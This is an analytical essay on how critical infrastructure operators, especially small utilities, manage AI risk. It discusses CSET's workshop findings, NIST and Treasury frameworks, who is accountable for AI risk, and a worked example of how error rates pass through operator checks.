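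Outside experts doubted how much it would achieve. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, warned that the Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles the reports had too few analysts. Most researchers will also keep reporting flaws directly to software makers. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a cybersecurity lawyer raised the familiar problem of liability, warning that a bank could face regulators or lawsuits over what it submits.

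Gold Eagle fulfils a small part of what CSET asked for. It shares information across sectors on vulnerabilities, which could include flaws in AI software, but it does not collect AI safety failures or study how operators use AI. It would help small operators most by explaining how to protect machines they cannot patch. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the clearinghouse could do this, though a utility would still need someone to carry out the advice.

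### New help for small organisations

Several non-government groups have offered more direct help. CSET followed its report with advice for small and medium-sized enterprises. It recommends five first steps: assessing readiness, setting rules for employees' own use of AI, choosing a suitable task, limiting the project and prioritising protections. CSET again favours buying AI as a service, and recommends giving the tool access only to the data and functions it needs. Its top priorities for protection are controlling data, securing infrastructure and testing the model.

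This is easier to follow than the 2024 report, and it accepts more readily that waiting may be the right decision. CSET cites early research suggesting that small businesses gain from letting others adopt AI first. But waiting does not keep AI out of an organisation. A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn report, also cited by CSET, found that 75% of employees already used AI at work, mostly without their employer's explicit approval or guidance.

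The advice is for small organisations in general, and its examples of AI uses include customer service and writing code, but not cyber defence. It therefore does not settle whether a small water company should wait before buying an AI tool that detects intruders.

A pilot that the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced with OpenAI in September may provide some evidence. The center is a non-profit that runs the ISAC for state and local governments. In the pilot, governments and infrastructure organisations of different sizes will use OpenAI's technology to find and check security weaknesses, decide which to fix first and support the repairs. The partners plan to publish guidance and lessons learned.

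Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, and federal support for their information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) has changed, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The Center's pilot with OpenAI tests roughly what CSET hoped for, an outside AI service that makes up for missing staff. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a good result, so the published lessons will be more useful if they include false alarms and the staff time the tools required.

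### Is AI the missing piece?

In 2026 attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with non-operational equipment, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Greig does not describe any use of AI in the attacks.

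All of these are failures of basic security, which, at least for these utilities, was a more urgent need than AI. A utility can change a password or take a pump controller off the internet without AI, and an AI tool that detected the intruders would not have fixed the weaknesses that let them in.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) starts from a similar view. The 100-day project, which began on September 3 and ends on December 10, brings together volunteers to help "cyber-poor" operators of essential services such as water, electricity and medical care. Its organisers consider these operators unlikely to deploy AI defences. They suggest simpler measures, such as disconnecting what an operator cannot protect and holding a "Day Without Internet" drill in which staff practise running the service by hand. The project's team includes David Batz, probably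 the same David Batz who co-wrote the CSET report.

This approach fits the water attacks better than CSET's argument that small operators need AI for defence. But small operators lack precautions and AI for some of the same reasons. A utility without security staff may not know that a contractor left a controller open to the internet, and it will also struggle to supervise an AI tool. Money is only part of the explanation. Greig reports that only 7 of 22 federal civilian agencies had fully met White House requirements to list their networked OT and other connected devices, two years after the lists were due.

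AI could help a small team with the basics by finding exposed devices and ranking which to deal with first, which the OpenAI pilot is meant to test. This use also avoids much of the data problem, because a default password is a weakness no matter how the pump normally runs. The utility can add an anomaly detector for the plant later, once it has fixed the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit.

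## Who should answer for AI risk, and which guidance applies?

Someone at the utility has to decide when that anomaly detector is ready for use, and answer for it if it fails. Crichton and colleagues found that it was often unclear who that person should be. They recommend that every operator make responsibility for AI risk clear and manage that risk alongside its other risks. They also found that operators struggled to work out which of many overlapping guides and laws applied to them. CSET has since condensed much of the guidance, and the financial sector has its own framework, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not finished its AI guidance for critical infrastructure.

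### The "hot potato"

One workshop participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives toss to one another. This could happen with the generator maintenance tool described earlier. The chief information security officer would worry about the new link between the office network and the plant. The chief data officer would want to know which readings the vendor keeps, and the chief information officer whether the tool works with the company's other software. The chief technology officer may have chosen the tool. With all four involved, each can assume that another is in charge.

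NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not settle the matter. One of its provisions, Govern 2.1, calls for clear, documented roles in managing AI risk, but gives little detail on who should fill them. Operators had tried several arrangements by 2024:

- Some appointed a new chief AI officer.
- Some gave the job to a chief resilience officer.
- Some divided it among several officers.
- Some gave an existing officer a second role, usually the chief data officer.

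The most common arrangement was to divide responsibility for AI risk or add it to an existing role, although Crichton and colleagues thought this might prove less permanent. Participants disagreed about who should be responsible, so the report suggests that an operator could create a chief AI officer or, if it does not want a new position, bring the relevant leaders together in a forum. For small operators and those that use AI very narrowly, Crichton and colleagues prefer an existing officer or, at a local provider, a specific board member.

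The advice for small operators is sensible, since a water company with a few IT staff does not need a chief AI officer. The forum is the weakest option because it can recreate the original problem unless one member has the final say. The report also does not say what powers the person responsible for AI risk should have. Someone who cannot delay a purchase or order staff to switch off a tool would take the blame for other people's decisions.

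### Managing AI risk with other risks

Enterprise risk management means handling all of an organisation's major risks together, so that its leaders can compare them and decide which to reduce and which to accept. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how to include technology risks in this process. Parts of the organisation record their risks in registers, which are used to build a risk profile for the whole enterprise.

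For the generator tool, an entry in the register might give the chance of bad advice, the cost of a broken generator, the precautions in place and the name of the person responsible. The directors could then weigh this risk against a flood or a fuel shortage, which is the main reason to avoid a separate process for AI. Bad advice from the tool matters because it may cause an outage, an injury or a large bill, and the company already has to manage those.

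Crichton and colleagues recommend that operators base their AI risk practices on NIST's AI framework and use tools such as Dioptra, NIST's platform for assessing AI models. They acknowledge that many operators built their existing practices on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework, and need more guidance on how to fit the AI framework into those practices.

### Pass-or-fail rules and tools that sometimes err

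Operators of critical infrastructure face many regulations, and many operators have what the report calls a "compliance culture", in which an organisation either meets a requirement or does not. This works poorly for AI, which gets some decisions wrong. Crichton and colleagues therefore want a "risk-aware culture" that focuses on making harm less likely.

Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 decisions a day and is right 99.9% of the time. It makes about one error a day, or 365 a year. If the operator's checks catch 95% of the errors, about 18 a year still get through. The table compares this tool with a worse and a better one under the same checks.

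| Accuracy | Errors a year | Errors a year that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3,650 | about 180 |
| 99.9% | 365 | about 18 |
| 99.99% | about 37 | about 2 |

A rule that the tool must never make a wrong decision would reject all three, because even the 99.9% tool has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of going a week without an error. The operator would get no credit for buying a tool that makes a tenth as many errors, or for adding checks. A different pass-or-fail rule might require only that the operator test the tool and have staff review its output. All three tools could then pass, although the worst lets through about 100 times as many errors as the best.

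A risk-based rule would consider the consequences of the 18 errors. Pendleton and colleagues note that an AI failure at a bank might mean an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility might cut off power or water. If each missed error costs the bank $200, the yearly cost is under $4,000, which the bank may reasonably accept. If one missed error in 100 cuts off a town's water, the utility can expect an outage about every five and a half years from this tool alone, so it would probably want stronger checks or choose not to use the tool.

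These averages can be misleading. A faulty sensor might cause hundreds of errors in one afternoon, an attacker could cause errors on purpose, and staff may miss the errors that look most plausible. The operator also has to know the error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 representative test decisions without an error. A large bank can collect that many quickly, but a small utility's generators may not fail often enough to provide a realistic test.

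The report also overstates the contrast between pass-or-fail rules and managing risk. A regulator can write a pass-or-fail rule that allows for error, such as a limit of 20 missed errors a year, or one that sets a maximum pressure for AI commands. Such limits are easier to enforce than a general duty to keep risk low, which an operator can interpret in its own favour. It is sensible to judge the tool by its error rate and the consequences, and also to set firm limits on what it can do to equipment.

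### Is it an AI risk or a cyber risk?

An operator that accepts this approach must still decide who handles which risk. The report's example is AI that helps a bank decide credit scores, a critical function in finance. Crichton and colleagues conclude that the risk spans both safety and security, even though bias against one group of applicants looks like an AI safety problem and belongs under NIST's AI framework.

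They do not explain how this could be a security problem, but an intruder who altered the training data could produce the same unfair scores as a careless developer. As with the bad maintenance advice, the bank would not know at first which was the cause, or whether to call the security team or the people who built the model. If the two teams report to different officers, the case may wait while they decide who should handle it.

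The report therefore raises the question of whether organisations need to separate AI risks from other risks at all. NIST's AI framework advises treating AI risks along with other critical risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy. Participants wanted more guidance on how to do that. For a small operator, a single process is clearly better, for the same reason that joint reporting channels are.

### Overlapping frameworks

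NIST's separate frameworks make a single process harder to build. The Cybersecurity Framework has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The AI framework has four: govern, map, measure and manage. An operator that follows both will find much of the same governance advice twice, in different words.

The cybersecurity and privacy frameworks both have a "protect" function, which covers safeguards, while the AI framework has none. An operator can borrow safeguards from the Cybersecurity Framework, but they may not cover weaknesses that only AI systems have. Some methods also change when people apply them to AI. For example, Crichton and colleagues say that red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, does not always carry over directly.

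In addition to NIST's frameworks, operators may have to consider principles from the Federal Trade Commission and various standards from the International Organization for Standardization. Participants complained that the combined list of practices was a burden even for well-resourced organisations, and that nobody told them which to adopt first.

Crichton and colleagues recommend that government agencies work with each sector to write guidance for it, including "profiles", which adapt a general framework to a particular sector or use. They also suggest that trusted outside organisations might produce this guidance faster than government. Sectors should develop their own best practices, with contributions from both small and large operators. Small operators' contributions matter most for deciding which practices come first, because a rural utility can't adopt 200 at once as a large bank can,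 and needs to know which ten to start with.

### Different laws in different places

Guidance is mostly voluntary, but operators must also obey laws that differ from place to place. In 2024 the United States had no overarching federal law on privacy or cybersecurity, and states had made their own rules. Operators that did business abroad also had to follow foreign laws, notably the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and its newer Artificial Intelligence Act.

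Suppose a telecommunications company wants to train a customer-service chatbot on records of past calls. It must check whether each state and country where it operates allows that use of the data, and it could be penalized for a mistake in any of them. The company may decide that the chatbot is not worth the trouble. Participants feared that separate AI laws would add more requirements. The problem is greatest for AI that deals with customers or learns from their data. It would affect a local water company that uses AI to monitor its pumps much less.

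The report recommends that government harmonise these rules but does not say how. Some participants wanted future state and federal AI laws to be harmonised too. Congress could pass one law that overrides the states, or regulators could keep their own rules but agree on definitions and accept one another's audits. Neither method would remove the European rules. A single federal law would be simplest for operators, but it could weaken protection in the strictest states.

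### CSET's attempt to condense the guidance

CSET took up part of the task itself in *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which combined 52 guidance documents into one framework. The documents contained 7,741 recommendations, which the researchers reduced to 258 on 34 topics (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*). The framework covers governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response together, so an operator does not have to classify a risk before looking up what to do.

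CSET's April 2026 guide, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, explains how to carry out the recommendations. It draws on more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources, and cites the concern that participants at the June 2024 workshop raised about putting guidance into practice. It sets out steps for each stage of adopting AI, from planning to improvement, and includes a part called "Protect", the function missing from NIST's AI framework. It names the teams most likely to be involved in each step but deliberately doesn't prescribe roles, so the operator must still decide who answers for the result.

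According to the guide, AI models are essentially software, and organisations should adapt their existing processes wherever possible. This supports the 2024 advice to manage AI risk alongside other risks. But the guide focuses on generative AI and advanced models, while much of the AI that operators have long used is older machine learning.

It is also written for every sector and acknowledges that "the one-size-fits-all problem remains", though later work is meant to address parts of it. Reducing the recommendations by a factor of 30 helps anyone who would otherwise read 52 documents. But 258 recommendations are still a lot for a small utility, and a general guide cannot specify how many errors a water treatment plant can tolerate.

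### NIST's unfinished profiles

NIST is working on two profiles that could help. One, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 16, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers three overlapping subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. Because the Cybersecurity Framework has a protect function, this profile could supply much of what the AI framework lacks.

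NIST's draft profile would not reduce the number of guidance documents, because it adds to the Cybersecurity Framework and replaces nothing, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026). The firm also expects that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and in November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

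The other profile is for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) describe its aims in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a short concept note from April 7. The profile would reconcile the terms that AI and infrastructure specialists use, account for old equipment and limited resources, and help operators tell vendors what they need. It would also address the need for systems that behave predictably and fail safely. One example is an autonomous vehicle with a separate fail-safe controller that behaves the same way every time. This design is close to the combination of risk-based judgement and firm limits described above.

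These aims closely match the workshop's requests, and the two may be directly connected. CSET's 2024 report names a Martin Stanley and a Kat Megas among the participants, probably the same people who worked on NIST's profiles. But NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on September 30, 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note, which gives operators nothing to follow yet.

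NIST is also revising the AI framework that profile will be based on. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes would add a protect function. NIST's draft handbook for executives, which NIST (2026) announced in October, may be more useful because it includes an overview of how the main frameworks relate. For plants, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), also a draft, follows the Cybersecurity Framework and has more on fitting OT risk into enterprise risk management.

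On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI", so NIST's website now lists the Cyber AI Profile as the Cyber SI Profile. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now but creates a terminology problem for people who run governance programmes. An operator may find the same kind of system under one name in the law and another in federal guidance.

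### A framework for finance

The financial sector already has the guidance the workshop asked for. On February 19, 2026, the Treasury released a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a lexicon of common terms. The framework adapts NIST's AI framework to financial institutions, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. Government and industry bodies in the sector developed the framework together.

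An institution begins with a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The framework sorts its 230 control objectives, or specific aims for managing risk, by stage of adoption, so that an institution can do more as its use of AI grows (Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes the method). Its intended users range from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). The list is not much shorter than CSET's 258 recommendations, so the most useful feature for a small bank should be the sorting, which gives it a place to start.

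The framework is voluntary, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference in examinations, audits and contracts, even where no regulator formally adopts it. A bank might then work through the framework's 230 objectives to satisfy an examiner, which is the compliance culture CSET wanted operators to leave behind. It might still not learn how often its own tools are wrong.

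Finance was well placed to go first because of its resources and forums. The Cyber Risk Institute has urged international regulators to refer to the new framework. Other sectors can copy the questionnaire and the stages, but they can't copy many of the limits on error, because a utility cannot take back contaminated water the way a bank can often reverse a bad payment.

### What security chiefs reported in 2026

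A study by the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, suggests that many of the 2024 problems persist. Chief information security officers from defence, energy, health, financial services and IT reported on AI in their sectors. The alliance then used AI tools to identify eight findings common to all five reports. Larry Clinton, the alliance's president, published the results in a series of posts.

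All five sectors reported that organisations were adopting AI faster than they could govern it, even where they had mature, well-funded programmes. They also said that yearly assessments and fixed certificates no longer work, because AI systems retrain, gain new tools and change their behaviour between reviews. In the worked example, a tool that was right 99.9% of the time in January might be right only 99% of the time by June, and ten times as many errors would get through before the next yearly review.

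Clinton also says that sectors, agencies and vendors still have no common vocabulary for AI risk and classify the same system differently. He adds that requirements designed for large companies can push essential small providers out of a market. Participants told CSET much the same on both points two years earlier.

The study is useful but limited evidence. Security chiefs know their own organisations well, but they may see AI mainly as a security problem. AI tools that look for common ground among five reports may make them seem more alike than they are. The finding that all five sectors prefer incentives to uniform mandates needs particular care, because it suits the companies that would have to obey the mandates. The finding about yearly reviews is more convincing, since it follows from how the systems change.

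Clinton, of the alliance, argues that policymakers rely on old distinctions between sectors that AI may erase, while CSET's Crichton and colleagues want more guidance for each sector. The CSET report's findings support a position between these two, because it describes similar problems across sectors but very different consequences, such as physical danger in energy and loss of confidence in finance. Rules on who may give an AI agent access to other systems could therefore be much the same in every sector, but limits on error would have to differ.

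All five sectors held that accountability for AI risk belongs with the board and must be based on evidence. This goes further than CSET's advice, which mentions board members only for local providers, but the two are compatible. The board can decide how much risk to accept, and a named officer can manage it from day to day. The evidence is harder to provide because, Clinton reports, there are not yet enough competent independent assessors.
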